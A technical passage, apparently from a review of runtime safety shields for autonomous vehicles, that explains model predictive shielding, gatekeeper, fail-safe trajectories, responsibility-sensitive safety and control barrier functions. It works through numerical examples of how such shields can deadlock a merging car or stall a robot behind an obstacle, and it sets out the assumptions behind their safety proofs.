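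*Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* describes a similar design, tested on highway scenes in the traffic simulator SUMO. It reports safe lane changes and "a considerable level of efficiency" at different traffic volumes.

Lane changing is an easy test for deadlock, however, because a car that finds no gap can usually carry on in its own lane and try again later. The merging car cannot keep doing this, because its entry lane ends at a barrier after 150 m.

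*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style layer for learned systems because completely verifying realistic ones is not yet possible.

### Model predictive shielding

The decision logic still needs a way to tell whether the backup would work. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, does this by simulation at every time step:

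1. The shield simulates the planner's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre for up to *N* further steps.
3. If the simulated car reaches a state in which it can remain safe for ever, such as standing still clear of obstacles, and breaks no safety rule on the way, the real car carries out the planner's action.
4. Otherwise the real car carries out the backup action.

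Bastani calls a state recoverable if the simulated backup succeeds from it. He proves safety by induction. From a recoverable state, the shield either lets the car move to another recoverable state or starts a backup that is known to work.

Suppose the merging car is 8 m from the barrier at 10 m/s, and its planner outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The shield checks every 0.1 seconds, and its backup manoeuvre is to brake at 8 m/s². After one step of acceleration, the car would be 6.99 m from the barrier at 10.2 m/s and would need 6.50 m to stop, so the shield allows the action. A second step would leave 5.96 m, but the car would then need 6.76 m to stop, so the shield rejects that step and brakes instead. If the car brakes all the way, it stops about half a metre short of the barrier.

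The car doesn't have to brake to a stop, because Bastani's shield returns control to the planner as soon as the planner's action passes the check again. In this example, that happens at about 4 m/s. The car then approaches the barrier in alternating bursts of acceleration and braking.

Bastani divides the backup into a recovery policy, which brings the machine to a safe resting state, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. He suggests that a car's recovery policy may simply slam on the brakes. Without a recovery policy, the only recoverable states are those in which the machine is already at rest. Any movement would leave the recoverable set, so in Bastani's words "the robot will never move".

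The computing time grows only in proportion to *N*. If a calculation takes too long, the shield can safely treat the check as failed and brake.

The guarantee depends on an exact model of the machine and accurate perception. Bastani considers fixed obstacles such as walls, buildings and trees, but a shield for traffic also has to predict how other vehicles will move. He tested the method by balancing a pole on a simulated cart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) removes the need for an exact model by learning the machine's dynamics from data and including the remaining uncertainty in the safety check. Its safety proof still makes no assumptions about the planner.

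The backup also has to suit the situation. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a halt needs enough distance. The halt must also end somewhere safe, so checking one step at a time is a problem at junctions. For example, a car waiting to cross a road might see a gap of six seconds. If it drove forward one step too far and then braked, it would stop in the path of the next vehicle. The check therefore fails, even though the car could have crossed the road in four seconds.

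### Searching for a later switch

The gatekeeper method removes this obstacle by allowing a later switch to the backup. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) places it between the planner and the low-level controller, where it simulates candidate trajectories. Each candidate follows the planner for a time *T* and then switches to the backup. A candidate is valid if the car stays safe throughout and ends in a state from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. The shield searches for the largest valid *T* up to a fixed horizon.

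For the car at the junction, a *T* of 0.1 seconds may fail while a *T* of 4 seconds passes, because after 4 seconds the car is on the far side and can stop there. The car commits to this candidate and can keep following it even if later searches find nothing better. However, for part of the crossing the car cannot safely stop and relies on the gap lasting as forecast. Model predictive shielding, by contrast, keeps a working backup available at every step.

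*Backup-Based Safety Filters* proves that gatekeeper leaves the planner's command unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided that both use the same backup and the same predictions. The two methods use the same candidates and the same validity test, but model predictive shielding tries only one value of *T*, the length of a single step. Gatekeeper's search includes that value.

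The review also identifies a source of conservatism in both methods, which it calls "safety evaluation on backup". Both check whether the backup would succeed after the planner has driven for some time, rather than whether the planner's own driving would remain safe. The shield can therefore take control away from a good planner because the backup is poor.

Two simulated scenes in the review show the practical difference. In one, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup was to drive into a pocket in the side wall and stay there. In the other scene, a car drove at 10 m/s along a five-lane highway. Its own lane was clear and there was a moving vehicle in the next one. The backup was to change to an empty lane further over. The figures are averages over five runs:

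| Scene | Method | Share of time under the planner's command | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes |

In the hallway, model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. This is closer to livelock than to deadlock, because the robot kept moving. With gatekeeper, the robot hid from the obstacle once and then reached the goal. Gatekeeper searched up to 10 seconds ahead and counted the goal as a safe place to stay. On the highway, model predictive shielding started unnecessary lane changes.

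These results show that a shield's switching rule alone can determine whether a robot arrives, since the planner and backup were the same in each comparison. They don't show how often this happens, because the scenes were chosen to bring out the difference. Dimitra Panagou, who wrote the review with three others, also helped develop gatekeeper.

According to the review, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if the search horizon is too short or the search tries too few values of *T*. A longer search takes more computing, although the candidates can run in parallel. In the hallway, running them in parallel cut the average time per decision from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as for model predictive shielding. A poor backup or an inaccurate model still makes either shield too cautious.

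### Fail-safe trajectories on a test car

The methods described so far use a fixed backup. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) instead compute a new backup in every planning cycle, aiming for what they call legal safety in arbitrary urban traffic. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, describes the procedure and its tests on a real car.

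The planner proposes an intended trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The shield then computes every position those road users could reach by driving legally. It uses these positions to find the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car could still escape safely, and attaches a fail-safe trajectory there. The fail-safe trajectory brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The car may follow the intended trajectory only if the shield has found a fail-safe trajectory for it. If the shield finds none in the next cycle, the car continues on the last verified trajectory, including its fail-safe part. Normal driving resumes once the shield can verify a new intended trajectory.

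Pek and Althoff sketch an induction proof like Bastani's, starting with the car at rest. If the shield can verify the first intended trajectory, the car sets off. Otherwise, the fail-safe trajectory is to stay at a standstill. The proof therefore holds even if the car never sets off.

They carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series test car. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious program that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they put a foam dummy vehicle in the lane. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s, and after 7 seconds the shield braked it to a stop directly in front of the dummy.

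In another experiment, the test car's picture of its surroundings included a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked hard. The real car, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder because swerving could begin later than braking. In a third experiment, the car swerved round a foam pedestrian and then stopped. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments, but the traffic was fairly simple.

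To test the shield in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff used recorded drives. People drove the car four times along a 17 km route near Munich on a weekday afternoon, and the researchers later ran the shield on the data, treating the driver's current inputs as the intended trajectory. They report results for the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) found no new fail-safe trajectory, so the shield would have stepped in.

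About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The other half occurred in safe situations. Of these unjustified interventions, 61% occurred because the prediction did not include right-of-way rules. For example, when the car began to turn right, the shield considered that an oncoming vehicle might turn left into its path. Another 26% occurred because the optimisation software failed to find a trajectory. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

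Pek and Althoff conclude that the shield is not overly conservative. Their data support this for a car already moving with the traffic, but are weaker evidence about whether a car would get stuck. A human driver remained in control throughout, so no intervention affected what happened next. If the shield had braked, the car would have reached the next check at a lower speed and a different distance from the vehicles around it. The driver also had right of way on most of the route, so the car seldom had to find a gap in traffic that had priority, as the merging car does.

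### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A shield can also replace the simulation with a formula. Researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which provides such formulas. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition that software can check from current positions and speeds, paired with a proper response that is guaranteed to avoid a collision if it starts while the condition holds. Different rules cover different scenes, such as following, cutting in and crossing.

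The best-known rule concerns a car following another in the same lane. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it might accelerate at up to *A*. It then brakes at a comfortable rate *c*, while the front car may brake at an emergency rate *e*. The distance between them must exceed

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*A*ρ² + (*v* + *A*ρ)²/(2*c*) − *w*²/(2*e*),

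or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Take two cars at 10 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *A* = 3 m/s², *c* = 4 m/s² and *e* = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 5 + 0.375 m and reaches 11.5 m/s. It then needs 16.53 m to stop, while the front car needs 6.25 m. The required distance is

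5 + 0.375 + 16.53 − 6.25 ≈ 15.7 m.

These parameters are only illustrative, and the distance depends heavily on them. Hasuo cites an example with a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which reduces the distance to 10.9 m. In the merging scene, the vehicles on the main road drive at 10 m/s about 15 m apart. With the stricter values, they are too close together, and a car with this shield that joined them would brake even if nobody did anything unusual.

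Eberhart and colleagues show how RSS fits into Simplex. The decision logic checks the RSS condition, and the baseline controller carries out the proper response, which for the rule about following another car means braking at the comfortable rate. The system switches to this response when the condition fails and switches back when the condition is "robustly satisfied", meaning that it holds with some margin. Without a margin, a car near the limit could switch back and forth continually, but a margin also prolongs the intervention. They prove that this arrangement is safe and combine it with an extension of RSS that also guarantees that the car reaches a chosen stopping place.

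RSS assumes that others on the road behave responsibly. Pek and Althoff object that other road users may not, and that RSS therefore can't provide strong guarantees. Their own guarantee is similarly limited to legal behaviour by others, although their prediction method can adjust when it detects individual misbehaviour. In both approaches, a collision can still happen if another driver breaks the rules.

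Mobileye presents RSS on its website, and Hasuo mentions efforts to use it in standards, particularly IEEE 2846. The formula alone does not determine how a production car behaves, because the developer still has to choose the parameters, decide whether the check can override the planner or only records violations, and set the condition for returning control, which matters most once the car has stopped.

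### How a backup stop can trap the car

Every design above can return control to the planner after an intervention. But the car is trapped if the backup manoeuvre stops it where every useful way of leaving fails the shield's check.

This can happen even without moving traffic. Suppose a van ahead brakes hard and breaks down, and the car stops behind it. With both speeds at zero and the stricter values, the RSS formula still requires a gap of 0.66 m, because the car might accelerate during its response time. But the safety proof guarantees only that the car does not touch the van, so the car may stop closer than that. The condition then fails for as long as the van stays there, and a shield that uses this rule alone keeps the brakes on. The planner never gets control back, so it cannot reverse or steer round the van.

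A car would rarely stop so close. If both vehicles were travelling at 10 m/s, the required distance apart, and the car held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would stop about 4.4 m behind the van. The condition would hold there, and the planner would regain control.

The merging car is easier to trap. Suppose it is driving at 10 m/s alongside a gap, with 5 m to spare in front and behind, and its planner steers into the main lane. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the planner's action and then the backup manoeuvre, which brakes to a stop. When that step would take a corner of the car across the line, the simulated car stops partly in the main lane, 5 m or less in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. If the traffic model allows that vehicle to continue at its speed, the simulation ends in a collision and the check fails. The same thing happens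 at the next gap. Eventually the barrier is so close that the shield has to stop the car.

Stopping makes the merge harder. At 10 m/s, the car fitted into a 15 m gap. If it starts from rest, a vehicle behind it that does not slow down gains 25 m on it while it accelerates, as calculated earlier. If the car has stopped too near the barrier to pick up speed in the entry lane, it has to accelerate in the main lane. It then needs a gap of at least 30 m, made up of its own 5 m length and 25 m behind it, but the traffic leaves only 15 m.

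Small movements still pass the check. One step of acceleration from rest moves the car 1 cm, and it could stop again within 3 mm. The car can therefore creep up to the line, but any step that would cross it fails the check.

Gatekeeper could help before the car stops. Under Pek and Althoff's rules, the shield has to allow for vehicles behind the car while the car changes lanes, but once the car is in the new lane, the vehicles behind are responsible for keeping their distance. A switch to braking after the lane change could therefore pass the shield's check when an immediate switch would fail, provided that the lane change is safe. Once the car has stopped, a longer search doesn't help on its own. If the vehicle behind keeps its speed, it reaches the car before the car is up to speed, whatever value of *T* the shield tries.

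RSS with the illustrative parameters can block the merge at any speed. It has separate rules for cutting in, but suppose the shield simply requires the following distance on both sides of the merging car:

| Speed of the merging car | Distance required ahead | Distance required behind | Total gap, including the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 21.9 m | 26.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.9 m | 20.3 m | 27.3 m |
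| 10 m/s | 15.7 m | 15.7 m | 36.3 m |

The gap needed from rest is shorter than the 30 m calculated above because RSS accounts for braking by the vehicle behind, but it is still far longer than 15 m. With Hasuo's less cautious example values, the car would need 26.8 m to merge at 10 m/s, so it would still be stuck.

The car can leave if a long enough gap opens, or if another driver slows down and the shield's traffic model accounts for this. It cannot reverse along the entry lane to make room to accelerate, because other cars are waiting behind it.

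## Shields that correct the command, and the points where they stall a car

A shield that can only accept the planner's command or start the backup manoeuvre often changes more than it needs to. If the planner follows the vehicle ahead a little too closely, easing off the throttle may be enough. Control engineers build shields that make such small corrections with a control barrier function, which is a formula for the safety margin. The shield limits how fast this margin can shrink. Most corrections are mild, but at certain points the correction cancels the planner's command exactly, and the vehicle stops even though it could safely drive round the obstacle.

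### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function *h* gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set *S*, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The shield allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside *S* the margin may shrink quickly. Near the boundary it may shrink only slowly, and on the boundary it may not shrink at all, so the state never leaves *S*. Among the allowed commands, the shield takes the one closest to the planner's:

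*u* = the command that minimises |*u* − *p*|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*).

If *p* already meets the condition, *u* equals *p*. In the usual vehicle models, d*h*/d*t* depends linearly on the command, so the problem is a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step.

For the car driving at a wall, with distance *d*, speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance left over after an emergency stop. Let *u* be the car's acceleration and let α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a constant. The condition then becomes

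*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its maximum braking is 8 m/s², and *k* = 1 per second. At 20 m from the wall, the shield lets the planner accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At 15 m it requires braking of at least 1 m/s², and at 6.25 m, where *h* = 0, it requires the full 8 m/s². With *k* = 5, it would not require braking of 1 m/s² until the car was 8 m from the wall. A larger *k* therefore makes the shield intervene later and then brake harder.

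The difficult part is finding *h*. The distance *d* does not work directly, because acceleration affects distance only through speed. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the usual workaround, which applies the barrier condition in stages. For the wall, with a rate of 1 per second, the first stage requires the speed in metres per second to be no greater than the distance in metres. A car 10 m away at 10 m/s just meets this limit, but staying within it would require braking at 10 m/s², and the car can brake at only 8 m/s². The optimisation therefore has no solution, even though the car could stop in 6.25 m.

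*Backup-Based Safety Filters* says the main difficulty of the method is constructing *h* for vehicles with limited controls, and reviews a variant that derives *h* from a simulated backup manoeuvre. Engineers can also train a neural network to approximate *h*, as Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) did in *Reachability Barrier Networks* for three simulated cars that had to avoid each other. Their method wrongly classed about 1 to 2% of the test runs as safe, compared with 28 to 31% for an established learning method. When they widened the margin to reach a chosen level of statistical confidence, the network no longer classed any unsafe runs as safe, but it wrongly classed 7 to 16% of the runs as unsafe. The cars in their model drive at a fixed speed, so the simulation could not show whether the extra caution would make a car stop.

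### Planning a short safe trajectory

The barrier condition depends only on the present rate of change. A predictive safety filter plans further ahead by computing a short trajectory at every control step. Like Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories, this trajectory must end in a state where the car can remain safe, and the car follows the previous one if the filter can't find a replacement. Unlike their shield, which can only accept or reject the planner's trajectory, a predictive filter can alter a command slightly and let the car continue. It picks the qualifying trajectory whose first command is closest to *p*, and the car carries out only that command before the filter computes a new trajectory.

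This means the engineers have to describe only the safe end states, rather than find a formula that covers the whole of *S*, but it makes the optimisation at every step larger.

### A vehicle that stops behind a round obstacle

A very simple vehicle shows how a correction can cancel a command. It moves on a plane and can travel in any direction at exactly the velocity commanded. Its position is *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂), in metres, and its goal is the origin, (0, 0). The planner always proposes *p* = −*x*, so the vehicle heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. A round obstacle of radius 1 m has its centre at *c* = (2, 0), and the barrier function is

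*h* = |*x* − *c*|² − 1.

The gradient ∇*h* = 2(*x* − *c*) is the direction in which *h* grows fastest, which is straight away from the obstacle. When *p* fails the barrier condition, the solution of the quadratic program is

*u* = *p* + *m*∇*h*, with *m* = −(∇*h* · *p* + α(*h*)) / |∇*h*|².

The shield thus adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to meet the condition.

Suppose the vehicle starts at (5, 0), directly behind the obstacle as seen from the goal. It drives along the axis, slows down and settles at (3, 0), on the obstacle's edge. There *p* = (−3, 0), ∇*h* = (2, 0) and *h* = 0, so *m* = 6/4 = 1.5 and

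*u* = (−3, 0) + 1.5 · (2, 0) = (0, 0).

The planner still commands 3 m/s towards the goal, and the shield adds 3 m/s in the opposite direction. Driving round the obstacle would be safe, but neither the planner nor the shield produces any sideways motion, so the vehicle is in deadlock.

Control engineers call such a place an undesired equilibrium; "stall point" is a plainer name. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive an exact condition for it. For the simple vehicle, *x* is a stall point if and only if

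*h*(*x*) = 0 and *p* = −*m*∇*h* for some *m* > 0.

In words, the vehicle is on the boundary of the safe set and the planner's motion points straight into the obstacle. The vehicle must be on the boundary because *h* doesn't change while the vehicle is at rest, but whenever the shield corrects a command, it lets *h* fall at exactly the permitted rate, α(*h*). This rate must therefore be zero, which happens only at *h* = 0. The condition on the planner's motion rules out the point (1, 0) on the other side of the obstacle. That point is also on the boundary, but the planner's command there points away from the obstacle, so the shield does not intervene.

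Changing α or the formula for *h* does not remove the stall. On the boundary α(*h*) is zero for every choice of α, so α drops out of the calculation. Every valid formula for the same safe set has a gradient perpendicular to the boundary, and only the gradient's length can differ. Multiplying *h* by |*x*|² + 1, for example, makes the gradient at (3, 0) ten times as long and the factor *m* ten times smaller, so the correction is still (3, 0). *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number and location of the stall points never depend on the choice of *h*. Whether a stall point attracts nearby vehicles is also the same for a large family of formulas, including any two that differ by a positive factor of this kind. A wider safety margin changes the safe set, but it only moves the stall point. With an extra half-metre around the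 obstacle, the vehicle stops at (3.5, 0).

The predictive filter stalls at the same place. If one control step lasts 0.1 seconds, the planner's command would take the vehicle from (3, 0) to (2.7, 0), inside the obstacle. The permitted position nearest to (2.7, 0) is (3, 0), so the best first command is zero. The filter could plan a trajectory around the obstacle, but it ranks trajectories by how close their first command is to the planner's, and driving sideways ranks below standing still.

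A vehicle stalled against a round obstacle is easily freed. If something pushes it slightly off the axis, the shield still removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, but a small part along the edge remains. The vehicle's angle θ round the obstacle, measured from the stall point, then grows at the rate 2 sin θ per second. After a push of 1 cm, the vehicle slides round and leaves the edge in about 2.9 seconds; after a push of a thousandth of a millimetre, it takes about 7.5 seconds. Only vehicles that start exactly on the axis get stuck, and small errors in sensors and motors would free a real one.

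### A flat face that traps

Now replace the round obstacle with one that is 10 m wide and 2 m deep, like a lorry standing across the road. It occupies the area from *x*₁ = 1 to *x*₁ = 3 and from *x*₂ = −5 to *x*₂ = 5, with slightly rounded corners so that *h* is smooth. A vehicle that touches the flat face at (3, *x*₂) receives the command (−3, −*x*₂). The shield cancels the first component and leaves

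*u* = (0, −*x*₂).

The vehicle slides along the face towards the middle. If it first touches the face at (3, 4), it is within 20 cm of (3, 0) three seconds later. A push to either side no longer helps, because the vehicle slides back. The stall point is in the same place as with the round obstacle, but it now attracts every vehicle that reaches the face.

The difference comes from the shape of the boundary. A vehicle pressed against an obstacle slides in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. On the round obstacle, (3, 0) is the boundary point farthest from the goal, so the vehicle slides away from that point. On the flat face, (3, 0) is the nearest point to the goal, so the vehicle slides back to it. The vehicle escapes if the face bulges more sharply than a circle centred on the goal, here with a radius of 3 m, and is trapped if the face is flatter than that circle or hollow.

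Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, had already found a curvature test of this kind for a related design. Their controller has no separate planner. It takes the smallest command that reduces a measure of the distance to the goal, and relaxes that requirement where it conflicts with the barrier condition. They show that even a round obstacle can trap a vehicle. In their simulation, an obstacle of radius 1.5 m was centred 3 m from the goal, and the distance measure weighted sideways offsets six times as heavily as offsets along the line to the goal. The strong sideways pull held vehicles behind the obstacle, and one that started well to the side, at (4, 4), never reached the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic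 Programs*, located all the equilibria of such controllers for a much wider class of machines. According to Mestres and colleagues, designs that add the distance requirement can also stall a vehicle in the interior of the safe set, where it touches no obstacle.

Covering the flat obstacle with a round forbidden zone would remove the trap, but the zone would take up far too much space. The smallest circle that includes the obstacle's corners and excludes the goal has a radius of more than 13 m.

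### How many stall points there are, and what else can go wrong

No choice of planner removes every stall point around an obstacle. Some vehicles pass it on the left and others on the right, and those that start on the dividing line between the two groups can do neither. Mestres and colleagues show that, in systems with two state variables, the number of stall points is odd if the forbidden area is a single bounded obstacle. Of *k* stall points, (*k* + 1)/2 are saddle points, which almost every vehicle moves away from, and the other (*k* − 1)/2 attract vehicles. The best case is therefore one saddle point and no attracting points.

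Both examples fit the formula. The round obstacle has one stall point, a saddle. The flat obstacle has three: the trap in the middle of the face and a saddle at each of the two corners facing the vehicle. These corners separate the vehicles that slide to the middle from those that pass the end of the obstacle and reach the goal.

If the safe set is bounded and has no holes, the number of stall points is even, possibly zero, and half of them attract. A vehicle can therefore get stuck even with no obstacle in its path. In one of the paper's examples, the vehicle must stay inside a circle that contains the goal and has a radius of about 3.2 m. Its planner would reach the goal from anywhere, but takes a curved route that swings outwards first. The shield holds the vehicle at the edge of the circle, where it settles at an attracting stall point.

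The shield can also cause livelock, in which a vehicle keeps moving forever without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which a vehicle circles endlessly on the surface of a ball between it and the goal. Again, no other choice of *h* or α prevents this. With two state variables, engineers can rule out such cycles by making α steep enough, which in the wall example means braking later and harder.

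Some vehicles do not even stay within a bounded area. The barrier condition controls only *h*, and Choi and colleagues show that other parts of the state can grow without limit while *h* remains positive. For example, if a robot balancing on two wheels leans towards a wall, it has to roll towards the wall to get its wheels back under its weight. A shield that forbids this keeps the wheels from hitting the wall, but the robot falls over. Choi and colleagues give conditions under which the whole state stays bounded, and recommend checking them before using a barrier function.

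Kiss, Mestres and Mousavi (2026) write in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* that a full description of how shielded systems behave is still missing, even for the simplest classes. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions for stalls, unbounded motion and guaranteed arrival when the system is linear and the boundary is a straight line or flat plane.

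### What changes with a learned planner in traffic

These theorems assume that the planner, without a shield, would bring the vehicle to its goal from every starting point. Nobody has proved this for a learned driving planner, which may stop unnecessarily on its own. The counts of stall points depend on this assumption, so they do not apply to such a planner. The cancellation can still occur, because it requires only that the planner keep giving the same command in the same state. An engineer examining a stationary car can tell the two faults apart by checking *p*. If *p* would move the car, the shield is holding it still.

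The theorems also require an exact model of the vehicle, and the simplest examples use one that can move sideways. A real car stopped with its front right up against a flat obstacle cannot slide along it. It has to reverse first, but a planner that aims straight at the goal would not propose that. Delays and changes in tire grip add errors that the theorems do not cover.

A steady stream of traffic comes close to meeting the assumption of fixed obstacles, although traffic is where that assumption most obviously fails. The vehicles in the next lane are stationary relative to a car driving at the same speed. Suppose a merging car travels at 10 m/s directly beside one of them, and its planner's only goal is to be in the main lane at the speed of the traffic. The planner's command is then purely sideways, into the flat side of the other vehicle, and the shield cancels it. Nothing makes the car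 speed up or drop back towards a gap. Every position along the other vehicle's side is therefore a stall point, much like an example by Mestres and colleagues in which the stall points form a continuous line.

The car is moving at full speed, so an observer wouldn't call this deadlock yet. But at 10 m/s it covers the 150 m entry lane in 15 seconds. When the barrier at the end forces it to brake, it drops back alongside the next gap, but it is now slower than the traffic and needs a longer gap than the one it missed.

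Real drivers vary their speed, which might eventually break the balance or keep a vehicle beside the car. The theory of fixed obstacles can't predict which is more common. It also covers only one shielded vehicle. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) addresses several robots whose barrier conditions bring them all to a stop.

### Ways out for a single vehicle

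The most direct remedy is to make the vehicle go around the obstacle. Near an obstacle, the shield can add a second condition that requires a minimum speed along the boundary in a fixed direction. If it requires 1 m/s in the direction of increasing *x*₂, a vehicle at the trap on the flat face reaches the corner after 5 seconds and continues to the goal. But the engineer has to choose the direction in advance. A vehicle that touches the face at (3, −4) would travel 9 m to the far corner when the near one is 1 m away. On a road, the fixed direction might lead into oncoming traffic. If the condition applies too far from the obstacle, it may also apply at the goal, which would prevent the vehicle from ever settling there. In a narrow lane, the second condition may contradict the first and leave no permitted command.

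Reis and colleagues add rotation by gradually turning the distance measure near the obstacle, so that the direction towards the goal never lines up with the direction into the obstacle. They prove that this leaves no stall points on the boundary, and in their simulations every vehicle reached the goal. The proof doesn't rule out endless cycling. It also requires a vehicle that can move in every direction and an explicit distance measure that the controller can turn, which a trained network doesn't provide.

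A second approach changes the planner's command. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for a round obstacle and a simple vehicle that can move in any direction, there is always a planner that leaves just one stall point, a saddle. They also show that an engineer can't recognise this planner by its performance on an open road, because two planners can approach the goal there at the same characteristic rates even though only one of them creates a trap behind the obstacle. For a U-shaped obstacle, they give an example in which every planner of the usual linear kind leaves a trap.

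In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate the search. Their program simulates the shielded vehicle from many starting points and adjusts the planner and the shield together to bring the vehicle closer to the goal, always keeping the planner able to reach the goal when there are no obstacles. In simulations, the method removed traps while the vehicle remained safe.

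Besides the planner, the program adjusts α and the meaning of "closest". The shield can measure the difference between *u* and *p* with weights that make some corrections cheaper than others. Unlike *h* and α, these weights can move a stall point or remove it. In the quadratic program, they enter as a matrix *G*, and the correction then points along *G*⁻¹∇*h* instead of ∇*h*. Suppose *G*⁻¹ has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 20). On the flat face, each metre per second of push away from the obstacle now brings 2 m/s of upward push. The correction is (3, 6), which leaves

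*u* = (−3, −*x*₂) + (3, 6) = (0, 6 − *x*₂).

The vehicle slides up the face towards *x*₂ = 6 and clears the corner at 5. Instead of three stall points, there is now one, a saddle on the lower corner. But if the last entry of the matrix is 5 instead of 20, the vehicle rounds the corner and gets stuck on the obstacle's upper side, at (2, 5).

The correction is also more than twice as large as the original one, so the shield no longer makes the smallest possible change in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues optimise linear systems among fixed obstacles, and the weights that suit one obstacle may not suit the next. To adjust a learned planner's command, engineers have to retrain the planner and test it again. This removes part of the appeal of a shield, which was meant to work with any planner.

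The third remedy leaves the planner and shield unchanged and temporarily changes the planner's goal. A higher-level program detects when the vehicle has stopped even though its planner is commanding motion. It then sets intermediate goals, such as (4, 7), then (0, 7), and finally the origin. From the trap at (3, 0), the first goal produces the command (1, 7), which leads away from the face and past its end. The shield remains active, so a badly chosen intermediate goal might waste time but cannot cause a collision as long as the shield's assumptions hold.

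This program needs a map of the surroundings good enough to find a way round, and a rule for deciding when a stop has lasted too long. If it waits 10 seconds before acting, the vehicle loses 10 seconds at every stall. It must also keep the intermediate goal long enough. If it restores the original goal when the vehicle is at (3, 4), still 1 m short of the corner, the vehicle slides back to the middle of the face and the detour starts again. The merging car could use the same method by aiming for a place beside the next gap instead of straight across. It would have to choose that place while it still had enough entry lane left to match the speed of the traffic.

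## How shields are verified and what the proofs assume

The guarantees described so far hold only under the shield's assumptions. Most are proved by induction, which means showing that a claim is true at the start and that, if it is true at one step, it is also true at the next. Researchers differ mainly in how they prove the second part.

### The induction and its assumptions

Let *x*ₙ be the state at control step *n*. Let *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state that follows when the car carries out action *u* and the environment does *w*, which includes the moves of other road users and disturbances such as gusts of wind. *W* is the set of all values of *w* that the engineers consider possible. The proof then runs:

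1. The car starts in the safe set, so *x*₀ is in *S*.
2. Whenever *x*ₙ is in *S*, the shield releases an action *u* for which *f*(*x*ₙ, *u*, *w*) is in *S* for every *w* in *W*.
3. Therefore every later state is in *S*, and no state in *S* is a collision.

The check also has to cover the vehicle's motion between control steps. If the planner's action fails, a shield with a backup manoeuvre can use the manoeuvre instead.

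Hasuo proves a version for RSS that uses a list of rules instead of a single set. A drive complies with the list if, at every moment, either some rule's distance condition holds or the car is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition held. The second option matters because the gap may shrink below the required distance once the car starts braking. A drive that complies has no collisions. But the list would have to cover every driving situation, which Hasuo expects to take an enormous effort. In a situation that no rule covers, the planner operates on a best-effort basis and the proof no longer applies.

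The proof rests on four assumptions about the real world. The car has to know its state *x*, the function *f* has to describe how the car really moves, *W* has to include whatever other road users do, and the computer has to finish each check in time. Suppose a car at 10 m/s begins to brake 6.25 m from a wall, the last possible moment if it can brake at 8 m/s². Small errors then lead to a crash:

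| Error | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|
| The wet road allows braking of only 5 m/s² | 6.1 m/s |
| The wall is 0.5 m closer than the sensors indicate | 2.8 m/s |
| The brakes act 0.1 seconds late | 4.0 m/s |

A car can follow the RSS rule exactly and still crash if the assumption about other road users fails. In the RSS example, the two cars travel at 10 m/s, 15.7 m apart. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car can still hit it at about 7 m/s. Hasuo explicitly excludes such events, giving the example of a comet striking the front car.

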